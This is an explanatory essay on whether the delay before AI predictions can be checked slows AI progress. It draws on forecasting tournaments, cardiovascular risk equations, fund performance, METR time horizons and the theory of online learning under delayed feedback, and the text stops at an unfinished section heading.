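# Does delayed verification slow AI progress? Evidence from forecasting, clinical outcomes and investment returns

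## Tasks whose results arrive late

People can check a sum at once and a piece of code by running it, but they have to wait months or years to learn whether an election forecast, a doctor's prognosis or a decision to buy shares was right. They now use artificial intelligence (AI) for forecasts and decisions like these, chiefly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One common view is that quick feedback drives AI progress. If so, AI should improve more slowly on tasks whose results arrive late.

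### Three cases

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test in which AI systems and people forecast future events. One template question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise at least 10% above this month's figure by a given date. Forecasters give the probability of such a rise. In one version, the answer comes from ACLED, a database of political conflict, 90 days after the deadline for forecasts. The same question is also asked for seven other dates, from a week to ten years away.

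A forecasting question needs a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a yes. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI bots. A typical question was whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would file a registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15. Official filings give a clear answer to that question, but Metaculus annulled 30 of the tournament's 327 questions, so those 30 never produced a score.

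In the second case, a doctor wants to know how likely a patient is to develop heart disease. In 2023 the American Heart Association released PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate this risk for adults aged 30 to 79 who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. The inputs include age, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, smoking, diabetes and current medication. The association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide* gives the example of a 4% result, which means that 4 out of 100 people like the patient will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. A single patient's outcome can't show that 4% was wrong. The estimate is correct if about 4 in 100 such people develop the disease, which nobody can confirm until the ten years are up.

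The third case is a portfolio, a collection of shares or bonds that a manager runs for a client. The manager decides what to buy, hold and sell, but attaches no probabilities to these decisions. The usual test is whether the portfolio returned more than a benchmark, an index such as the S&P 500 that the client could have bought without paying a manager. A manager can calculate the return every day, but no event ends the test, and judging it over five years is a convention. The CFA Institute's *Overview of the Global Investment Performance Standards* sets out the rules that many firms follow when they report results. A firm must show at least five years of annual returns beside those of the benchmark, if the portfolio is that old, and build up to ten. It may not extrapolate a few months' return to a full year.

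The reason for waiting is that results over short periods are unstable. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of actively managed large-company US funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, against 79% over the whole of 2025. Luck is an even bigger problem. If results were coin flips, a fund that beat the median fund in one year would have a 6.25% chance of beating it in each of the next four. According to *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues), only 4.5% of the 334 large-company funds that were above the median in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025. Yet of the funds above the median in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% that coin flips would give. A client would therefore have seen signs of skill in the three years from 2023 but none in the five years from 2021.

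### Waiting and working

*Verification delay* is the time between giving an answer and being able to check it against what happened. The delay is three months for the protest question, ten years for the patient and, by convention, about five years for the portfolio.

The wait for a result is different from the time the task takes, though the two are easily confused. In the Metaculus tournament, bots had an hour and a half to answer each question and a team of ten professional forecasters had three days, while the events were decided between January and May 2026. A computer can calculate a heart-risk score in a moment, but checking the prediction means waiting a decade. Conversely, a programmer may spend two weeks on a program whose tests run in a minute. The two quantities need separate names because one rival explanation of AI's uneven progress is based on working time and another on the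 number of examples available to learn from, and neither includes the wait.

A result that arrives late can still be easy to check. Nobody could look up OpenAI's filings in January, but after March 15 anyone could do it in a few minutes. The portfolio is a slightly less clear example, because the manager keeps working and sees partial results throughout the five years.

For many questions, how long the result takes depends on the answer. If OpenAI had filed in February, the question would have resolved yes that day, but it could not resolve no before the deadline. A heart attack in the second year settles a patient's ten-year forecast immediately, while the forecast for a patient who stays well takes the full ten years to settle. Early results are therefore a skewed sample, because the only forecasts settled after two years are those for patients who had heart attacks.

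A *settled case* is a past question, patient or decision whose outcome is now known. Each new case brings a new delay, but older cases keep settling, and researchers can use those immediately. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested equations released in 2023 without waiting until 2033 for new outcomes. The study applied the equations to measurements from 24,582 people whom a national health survey had examined between 1999 and 2010, then compared the results with death records up to the end of 2019. Because those records show only deaths, the study couldn't test PREVENT's predictions of heart attacks and strokes that people survive.

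The PREVENT equations estimate risk over ten years, but they were developed from incomplete histories. The review *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* reports that about 3.28 million people were followed for 4.8 years on average. Statistical methods can account for this by counting each person for as long as the researchers could follow them. But with an average that low, fewer than half of the people can have been followed for the full ten years, so the last part of the ten-year estimate depends on data from a minority of them.

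### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance has not made a mistake if it fails to happen, so judging such forecasts requires a rule that gives partial credit. The most common is the Brier score. The score on one question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

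| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who claims to know nothing and answers 0.5 always scores 0.25. Raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 improves the score by 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it doesn't, so it improves the average score only if such events happen more than 80% of the time.

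How often is enough? Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who answers 0.7 will score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, for an average of 0.21. Answering 0.9 gives 0.01 seven times and 0.81 three times, an average of 0.25, which is no better than the know-nothing 0.5. An answer of 1.0 averages 0.30. The pattern holds for any event. If the true chance is p, the average score for a forecast f is

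p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when f equals p. So forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper", and Karger and colleagues use the Brier score partly for that reason. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. For an event with a true chance of 0.7 it is 0.21, which is the lowest average score any forecaster can achieve.

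Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome matters because a rule that used the plain difference would reward people, or machines, for exaggerating. Under that rule, a forecaster who believed an event had a 70% chance would expect an average penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

Some tournaments use other proper scoring rules. Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities and multiplying it by 100. If a question resolves yes, a forecast of 0.8 scores about 13 points more than a forecast of 0.7. Scores from the two systems cannot be converted into each other.

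### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten different events a 70% chance each and seven happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If the same person gives another ten events a 90% chance each and only six happen, the 90% forecasts were overconfident. Ten events are too few to tell, and a single event provides almost no evidence, so checking calibration requires many events whose outcomes are known.

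Forecasting platforms now have a great many settled questions. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the abstract of a study that used about one million of them from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events that the crowds gave a certain probability happened about that often, although the researchers also found systematic over- and underestimates in some areas of high consequence.

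Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of a sports market that assigns every team a 50% chance of winning every game. Half of the teams do win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless. A second market that named each winner with certainty and was wrong in 1% of games would be less well calibrated but far more informative. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first market and 0.01 for the second.

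The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the Metaculus tournament. About a third of its yes-or-no questions ended in yes, close to the site's long-run rate of 30%. A bot that answered 0.3 to every question would have been nearly calibrated, with an average Brier score of about 0.22. Any Brier score has to be compared with what a constant forecast like this would score on the same questions.

In medicine, poor calibration changes who gets treated. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) classes a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 3% to just under 5% as borderline and 5% to just under 10% as intermediate. Doctors use these bands to decide whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering statin and at what dose. Roger Blumenthal, who chaired the guideline's writing group, said that older scores had overestimated risk by 40% to 50%.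 An error of that size would turn a true risk of 4% into a reading of about 6% and move the patient from borderline to intermediate. Doctors had relied on the older scores for years, and it takes years of outcomes to expose such an error.

### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, a program gives the model an enormous quantity of text, and the model predicts each next word or word fragment from what came before. The program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that word more likely next time. Feedback at this stage is immediate because the text already contains the right answer, even when it describes slow events. A sentence about a patient who died after nine years takes no longer to learn from than one about a patient who died within a day.

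The second stage includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, developers can score an attempt in seconds and repeat this millions of times, but they cannot score a forecast about 2036 in 2026. If delay slows AI progress directly, it is most likely to do so in reinforcement learning, unless cases with known outcomes are enough for training.

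A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training text ends, though the model can still read later news if the program around it runs a web search, as the tournament bots do. The cutoff matters most for backtests, which test a model on past events using only what people knew beforehand. If the training text includes the result, the model can recall it instead of forecasting it. Karger and colleagues point out that published cutoffs are usually estimates and that later rounds of training can add newer information. They avoid the problem by asking only about events that have not yet happened, so they too must wait for their results.

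### The question

AI systems already do well on tasks with the shorter of these delays. The best models probably now match superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant gap between the top bots and ten professionals. These results alone don't show that delay is harmless, since the same systems might have reached this level sooner with faster feedback.

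Poor results on the slower tasks would not show that delay is the cause, because the three cases differ in much besides the wait. Forecasting platforms can offer about a million settled questions, and PREVENT drew on more than three million people, but the count of large-company funds began with only 334. Luck can also outweigh skill in investment returns for years. Whether AI does well or badly at such tasks, the reason could be the delay or something that tends to come with it.

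## What three explanations of uneven AI progress predict

AI systems that solve hard mathematics problems still fail at some tasks most people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it by subtracting the average human score on a task from the model's score, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human scores vary. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.0 standard deviations above human experts in a mathematics contest and 1.0 below the human average on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.3 above on the mathematics and 0.5 above on the puzzles, so the gap between the two tasks fell from 3.0 to 1.8.

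Comparing AI with human experts can hide the effect of slow feedback. Doctors and fund managers also wait years for results, so delay may hold them back as much as it does AI. An AI system could therefore match experts at such a task while improving at it far more slowly than at programming. Its rate of improvement is better evidence about the effect of delay than its ranking against experts at one moment.

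### The feedback-loop explanation

The *feedback-loop explanation* is the view that AI improves fastest where developers can check attempts quickly, cheaply and often. The AI researcher Jason Wei set it out in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei begins by comparing how hard problems are to solve with how hard their solutions are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a completed grid is easy to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

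The post then turns to training. A neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, learns most when it can make many small adjustments and the score that guides each one carries a lot of information. Wei lists five properties of a task that make this possible:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- a developer can check many solutions at once;
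- the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, with little noise;
- a developer can rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only marking them right or wrong.

Wei concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and calls this the "verifier's law". Wei predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei also considers speed of iteration critical, and says it is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

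The main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and repeatedly tries to improve on them. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 identical smaller hexagons. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, so the system can try a huge number of them.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argued in November 2025 that progress on a task depends on how far an AI can "practice" it (quoted in Willison 2025). The environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. A live election cannot be reset because it happens only once, but a past election can meet all three conditions. A developer can give a model the news up to October 2024 and ask it to forecast that November's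 US presidential election a thousand times, provided the model has not already learned the result.

The evidence for the verifier's law is limited. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far, but also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few benchmarks for tasks that are slow to check, and researchers can't use benchmark results to show that AI lags on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adds in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that benchmark designers may favour subjects where progress is about to come anyway. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only "solvable" tasks, and a defender can always call a task unsolvable if AI fails at it.

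Other causes of unevenness could be mistaken for slow feedback. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists ease of checking as one of several factors, and gives the example of business strategy, where nobody has a good way to tell what will work years later. The other factors include whether users can put everything relevant into text, whether somebody is trying to make the system fail, and whether the work is physical. A doctor who examines a patient notices things that never reach the medical record, so if AI does worse than that doctor at prognosis, the reason could be missing information rather than slow feedback.

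### Strict and lenient readings

Wei's argument can be read in two ways. On a *strict reading*, delay itself slows progress. On a *lenient reading*, delay slows progress only if it reduces the number of attempts that developers can score. Suppose researchers have 10,000 settled questions that took a week to resolve and another 10,000, equally hard, that took a year. On the strict reading, AI will still improve more slowly at the year-long questions, while on the lenient reading it will improve equally fast at both.

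Wei's remark about speed of iteration and the diet example support the strict reading, but the passage on answer keys supports the lenient one. Wei explains there that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Checking a solution to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of tests no longer has to read through code to see whether it works. A settled case likewise has a known answer. That answer may have taken ten years to produce, but a computer can now compare a prediction with it in a fraction of a second.

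Wei's reason for caring about speed also fits the lenient reading better. Learning depends on how many adjustments the network can make and how much information each score provides. Neither depends on how long ago the event happened or how long people waited for it. The text therefore supports the lenient reading on the whole for predictions.

A proposed action, unlike a forecast, may have no past results to check it against. Researchers have records of people who ate many diets, but probably none of people who lived on bison and broccoli, so somebody would have to try that diet and wait for the results. Wei draws a related distinction between ordinary machine learning, where a model learns from cases with known answers and then faces new ones, and AlphaEvolve's work on a single unsolved problem. AlphaEvolve's method of scoring many guesses and keeping the best doesn't work on an open forecasting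 question, because nobody can yet score guesses about 2036. An AI system has to learn from settled questions instead, and those lessons may not apply to the open one.

Two arguments for the strict reading hold even when many cases have known outcomes. First, if each round of a project has to build on the result of the previous one, a ten-year wait allows only four rounds in forty years, however many patients take part. Second, the data gets old while researchers wait for outcomes. Any patient known to have stayed well for ten years was first examined at least ten years ago, when doctors prescribed different drugs, and adding more such patients doesn't make the data more recent.

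Forecasting also does poorly on Wei's condition about noise. For events with a true chance of 0.7, always answering 0.7 gives an expected Brier score 0.04 better than always answering 0.9. But the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it takes about 84 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. In arithmetic, by contrast, a single check exposes a wrong answer. Noisy scores could therefore slow progress at forecasting even if every result arrived the same day.

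### The data-abundance explanation

According to the *data-abundance explanation*, AI improves fastest where it has many relevant examples to learn from. Morris and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that more or different training text might make a model's abilities more even. They add that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might make those abilities less even by pushing the model towards specific goals. They offer both ideas for developers to investigate and did not test either.

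A subject can have a lot written about it but few known outcomes. Journalists and analysts write about large American companies every day, but only 334 funds entered the five-year count of consistent winners. The press probably publishes far less about protests in Niger, yet the ACLED database can settle a new question about them every month. Heart disease has both a vast medical literature and many known outcomes, with the histories of 3.28 million people used in the PREVENT equations.

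The *text version* of the explanation implies that AI should do well on any subject that people write about a great deal, including investment. But much financial writing explains price movements after the fact, so a model trained on it learns how people explain a fall in prices and does not necessarily learn to predict one.

The *outcomes version* is close to the lenient reading of Wei, because in both, progress depends on the supply of settled cases. They differ on whether reusing those cases can make up for having few of them. A model can attempt the same settled question many times, so 1,000 questions can yield a million scored attempts. That would satisfy Karpathy's three conditions, but the model would still have only 1,000 examples and might learn their peculiarities instead of a general skill. If AI became good at a task after heavy practice on a small number of settled cases, that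 would be evidence against the outcomes version but not against the lenient reading.

### The task-horizon explanation

The *task-horizon explanation* is the view that AI is limited by how long a task takes a skilled person. It builds on a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the AI itself takes, or how far ahead someone is forecasting, which forecasters also call a horizon.

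David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, gave examples of how long tasks take people in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Identifying which of several files likely contains a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal tables somebody has scrambled takes an engineer about eight hours.

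METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If p is the chance of success, t the human time and h the model's horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t).

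When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is one half. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. With that value, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of 20-hour tasks and would reach 80% only when tasks are as short as eight hours.

One possible reason that longer tasks are harder, which METR mentions, is that they have more steps and an error at any of them can ruin the result. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about half of all 69-step tasks. If it halved its error rate, it could complete about half of all 138-step tasks. This could explain how working time holds AI back, but that claim goes further than METR, which uses working time chiefly to measure difficulty.

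The measured horizons have grown quickly. Rein put the best models at about two hours in September 2025. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the later Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, from November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year.

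The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's new, longer tasks add to this uncertainty because most of their human times are estimates.

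Performance on real work is also much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal's account of the same analysis, the actual horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

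METR's 2025 study of other domains used nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving system. Time horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Video length hardly affected how well models answered questions about videos, so METR decided that a horizon might not be a suitable measure there. None of these benchmarks involved waiting months for a result, so they can't separate the effect of working time from that of delay.

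### Working time on slow tasks

Applying the task-horizon explanation to forecasting requires knowing how long a skilled forecaster works on a question. The Metaculus tournament provides only an upper limit, because its professionals had three days per question. At eight hours a day, that is 24 hours of work, which is less than a working week, and they may have worked far less. If horizons in forecasting were as long as those in software, AI should already be able to do most of this work.

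That assumption is very uncertain. If forecasting were more like operating a computer through its screen, where the horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter, its horizon would be between 24 minutes and an hour rather than 40 hours. A single forecast also has no obvious pass mark, so to use METR's method, researchers would first have to define success, perhaps as a Brier score at least as good as a professional's over many questions.

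METR also counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and people can't easily split it up. By this rule, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a forecasting tournament with 300 questions has the same task length as one question. Reading a patient's records and estimating a risk usually takes minutes, as does choosing between two standard drugs. Managing a portfolio is harder to classify because each decision to buy or sell may take hours or days but depends on what the manager already holds. Five years of management might therefore count as one very long task.

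Working time may be a poor measure of difficulty for the shortest of these tasks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes, though it rose steadily outside that range. Judging by working time alone, a prognosis that takes a doctor five minutes could therefore be about as hard for AI as one that takes twenty-five.

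ForecastBench offers a cleaner comparison because it asks each such question about both near and distant dates. Researching the number of protests in Niger probably takes about as long for any of these dates, but the wait for the answer varies by a factor of about 500. If AI improves more slowly on questions about distant dates, working time is unlikely to be the reason.

### Whether skill carries over

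Models might also learn skills on quickly checked tasks and use them on slowly checked ones (the *transfer hypothesis*). A forecaster has to find relevant documents, read them accurately, calculate how often similar events have happened and notice when an argument contradicts itself. A model can practise all of these on mathematics, programming and search problems with known answers. But mathematics problems give little practice in judging uncertainty about the world, such as when 70% is a better answer than 90%.

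Rein suggests that if the methods behind progress in software are general, developers may find it fairly easy to apply them elsewhere, but says it is an open question how far they generalise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, treats this as the central question about METR's November results. METR had added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's own research, and the staff found none of the tests good enough to use. In another, models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did.

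These results suggest that transfer is incomplete, but they have little bearing on delay, because METR's staff could score the test designs without waiting for any event. The designs were hard to score because they didn't meet the first of Wei's five conditions, an agreed standard. An election forecast has the opposite problem, since the standard is clear but the result comes late. There are also signs of progress on judgment. Faisal reports that METR rated the designs from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

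Transfer makes the feedback-loop explanation harder to test, because a supporter can blame slow feedback if AI forecasts badly and credit skills learned elsewhere if it forecasts well. A direct test would be to train a model further on quickly checked tasks alone and measure whether its forecasts improve. If skills transferred fully, delay would hardly matter in practice, even if the strict reading is correct about training on the slow tasks themselves.

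### Predictions for four kinds of task

In the predictions below, "lags" means that AI improves more slowly in a field than at mathematics and programming, and "keeps pace" means that it improves about as fast. The predictions ignore transfer, which would reduce every predicted lag. The task-horizon row assumes that horizons in these fields grow as they have in software.

Clinical prediction best distinguishes the two readings of Wei, because an outcome can take ten years to learn, yet millions of past cases have known outcomes. Treatment choice distinguishes them less well. Medical records don't show what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment, so both readings imply a lag. Investment is the least informative of the four because few five-year records exist, luck strongly affects them, and part of the outcome may be impossible to predict.

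| Explanation | Tournament forecasting | Clinical prediction | Treatment choice | Investment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop, strict reading | Lags, especially on distant dates | Lags, especially over ten years | Lags | Lags over years, less in daily trading | Equal progress on short and long waits, given similar numbers of settled cases |
| Feedback loop, lenient reading | Keeps pace | Keeps pace for common diseases | Lags, because records cover only the treatment given | Lags, because few long records exist and scores are noisy | Slow progress despite plentiful settled cases and clear scores |
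| Data abundance, text version | Keeps pace on widely reported subjects | Keeps pace for common diseases | Keeps pace for common treatments | Keeps pace | No faster progress on subjects with more text |
| Data abundance, outcomes version | Keeps pace | Keeps pace for common diseases | Lags where few trials exist | Lags over years | Fast progress after practice on few settled cases |
| Task horizon | Keeps pace, equally on all dates | Keeps pace | Keeps pace | Keeps pace on single decisions, may lag on whole portfolios | Slow progress on tasks that take experts minutes |
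| Where predictions differ | Strict reading against the rest | Strict reading against the rest | Text version and task horizon against the rest | Text version, and task horizon for single decisions, against the rest | |

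## Waiting time versus the number of known outcomes

The two readings of Wei's argument disagree about tasks whose results arrive late but for which researchers already have plenty of results. Using such tasks as a test requires some care with the word "delay", because people use it for at least four things:

- *waiting time*, or how long it takes before anyone can check a single answer (the verification delay);
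- *settled cases*, or how many independent cases with known outcomes researchers have now;
- *revisions*, or how many times developers can change a method after seeing how the last version did;
- *credit assignment*, or how hard it is to tell which earlier step caused a late result.

A long wait can make the other three worse, but it doesn't have to, and each can be a problem even when the wait is short.

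### Five hundred questions a day

Suppose a system answers 500 new questions every day. The outcomes arrive after one day in one case and after 365 days in the other.

| Time since the start | Scored answers, one-day wait | Scored answers, 365-day wait | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 182,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 years | 364,500 | 182,500 | 50% |
| 5 years | 912,000 | 730,000 | 80% |
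| 10 years | 1,824,500 | 1,642,500 | 90% |

From the end of the first year, the system with the long wait stays 182,000 outcomes behind, but the gap matters less over time. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so after ten years an average based on the smaller total is only about 5% less precise.

The long wait reduces the number of revisions far more than the number of known outcomes. Suppose developers change the method, wait to see how the new version does, and only then change it again. In ten years they can do this about ten times with the long wait and over 3,600 times with the short one. The slow task then has 90% as many known outcomes as the fast one, but only 0.3% as many revisions. If each revision removed a thousandth of the remaining avoidable error, ten revisions would remove 1% of the initial avoidable error and 3,650 would remove 97%.

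Developers can use a single outcome to score a hundred versions of a forecasting system that all answered the same question. This doesn't work for treatments, since each patient usually gets only one. Developers can also test a revised forecasting system on settled questions without waiting for new outcomes.

### Outcomes that move together

The table counts every outcome as a separate piece of evidence, which is too generous. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, examine the problem for a forecaster who calls the winner in every US state. If the polls are wrong in one state they are probably wrong in others, so the forecaster's errors are correlated. Let σ² be the variance of a single call (scored as 1 if right and 0 if wrong), ρ the correlation between two calls in the same election, N the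 number of states and T the number of elections. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states reduces only the first term. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 states provide as much information as about 8.5 independent contests, and a million states would provide no more than ten independent contests would.

Finding out who is good at forecasting can take many years, even when each result arrives quickly. A forecast made on the eve of a US presidential election can be checked almost immediately, but these elections happen only every four years. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who guesses at random. Distinguishing a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% accuracy would take 2,588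 years.

A long wait can reduce the number of independent cases. If the system asks every day where the same 500 share prices will be in a year, today's questions and tomorrow's cover 364 of the same days. Ten years of such questions produce over 1.6 million scored answers but only about ten non-overlapping one-year periods. With a one-day wait, successive questions hardly overlap. Questions about 500 new patients a day would have less of this problem, because one patient's heart attack is rarely related to another's.

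### What delay costs a learner

Computer scientists study a formal version of this problem under the name *online learning*, in which a program makes one prediction after another and learns as the results come in. The usual measure is *regret*, the program's total penalty minus the total penalty of the best single method in hindsight. If ℓₜ(a) is the penalty for using method a on question t, such as a Brier score, and aₜ is the method the program actually used, then its regret after n questions is

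Rₙ = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σ ℓₜ(a).

A program that averages 0.24 over 100 questions on which the best method would have averaged 0.21 has a regret of 3. A good program's regret grows more slowly than the number of questions, typically in proportion to its square root, so the regret per question falls towards zero.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much regret delay adds. Let f(n) be an upper limit on regret without delay, and G the largest number of predictions that are awaiting results at any one time. In the *adversarial* case, where outcomes can follow any sequence, including one designed to defeat the program, the limit with delay is

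(G + 1) · f(n / (G + 1)).

In the *stochastic* case, outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. The limit is then

f(n) + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ,

where Δᵢ is how much worse method i is than the best one on average, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results outstanding for that method. Here delay adds a cost that doesn't grow with n once the number of outstanding results has levelled off.

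Delay does little harm when the world is stable, because a result from last year is as informative as one from this morning. The program can store results as they arrive and feed them in any order to an ordinary learning method, which works the same with or without a delay. The extra error comes from the predictions the program makes while it waits, some of which use a method it would have dropped if more results had arrived.

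In the adversarial case, old results may be misleading, so this trick fails. The program instead runs G + 1 separate learners and gives each new question to one that isn't waiting for a result. Each learner therefore gets its result before its next question, but it sees only a small share of the questions, and the learners don't pool what they learn. Weinberger and Ordentlich introduced this approach for fixed delays in a 2002 paper. They also proved that no other approach does better when each result lets the program score every method it might have used. An opponent can keep conditions the same for G + 1 questions and change them just as the first results come in.

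With the long wait, the 500-question system has 182,500 results outstanding. In the adversarial case, its guaranteed regret per question after ten years equals that of an undelayed program that has seen only ten questions (1,825,000 / 182,501). With the one-day wait, the equivalent is about 3,640 questions. These figures almost exactly match the numbers of revisions. The number of revisions therefore determines how much the program can learn in an adversarial world, while in a stable world the number of settled cases does.

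In the stable case, suppose the program must choose between always answering 0.7, the true chance, and always answering 0.9, which makes its average Brier score 0.04 worse. A year's wait then adds at most 0.04 × 182,500 = 7,300 points to the limit on total regret, while a one-day wait adds at most 20. Averaged over ten years of questions, the 7,300 points come to 0.004 per question, and over a century to 0.0004.

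*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) refines both results. It defines delay as the number of predictions made before a result arrives, so waiting time matters only through how many predictions are made during it. If results take ten years, a doctor who makes one prediction a month makes 120 before the first result arrives, while a hospital system that makes 500 a day makes about 1.8 million. The paper also splits regret into the part that would exist without delay and a part that depends on how much the program's own predictions change while results are outstanding.

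The claim that delay multiplies regret in the adversarial case is too pessimistic for *bandit problems*, where the program learns only the result of the option it chose. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025), the best achievable regret in that case is about √(KT) + √D, for K options, T rounds and a total delay of D. Delay therefore adds a term instead of multiplying the regret. With a fixed delay of d rounds, that term is about √(dT), which keeps growing for as long as the program runs. In the stochastic case, the extra term still stops growing. The paper's algorithm comes close to the best possible regret in both cases without knowing in advance which one it faces. It starts by assuming a stable world and switches methods if the results stop fitting that assumption.

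### Assumptions that fail for real events

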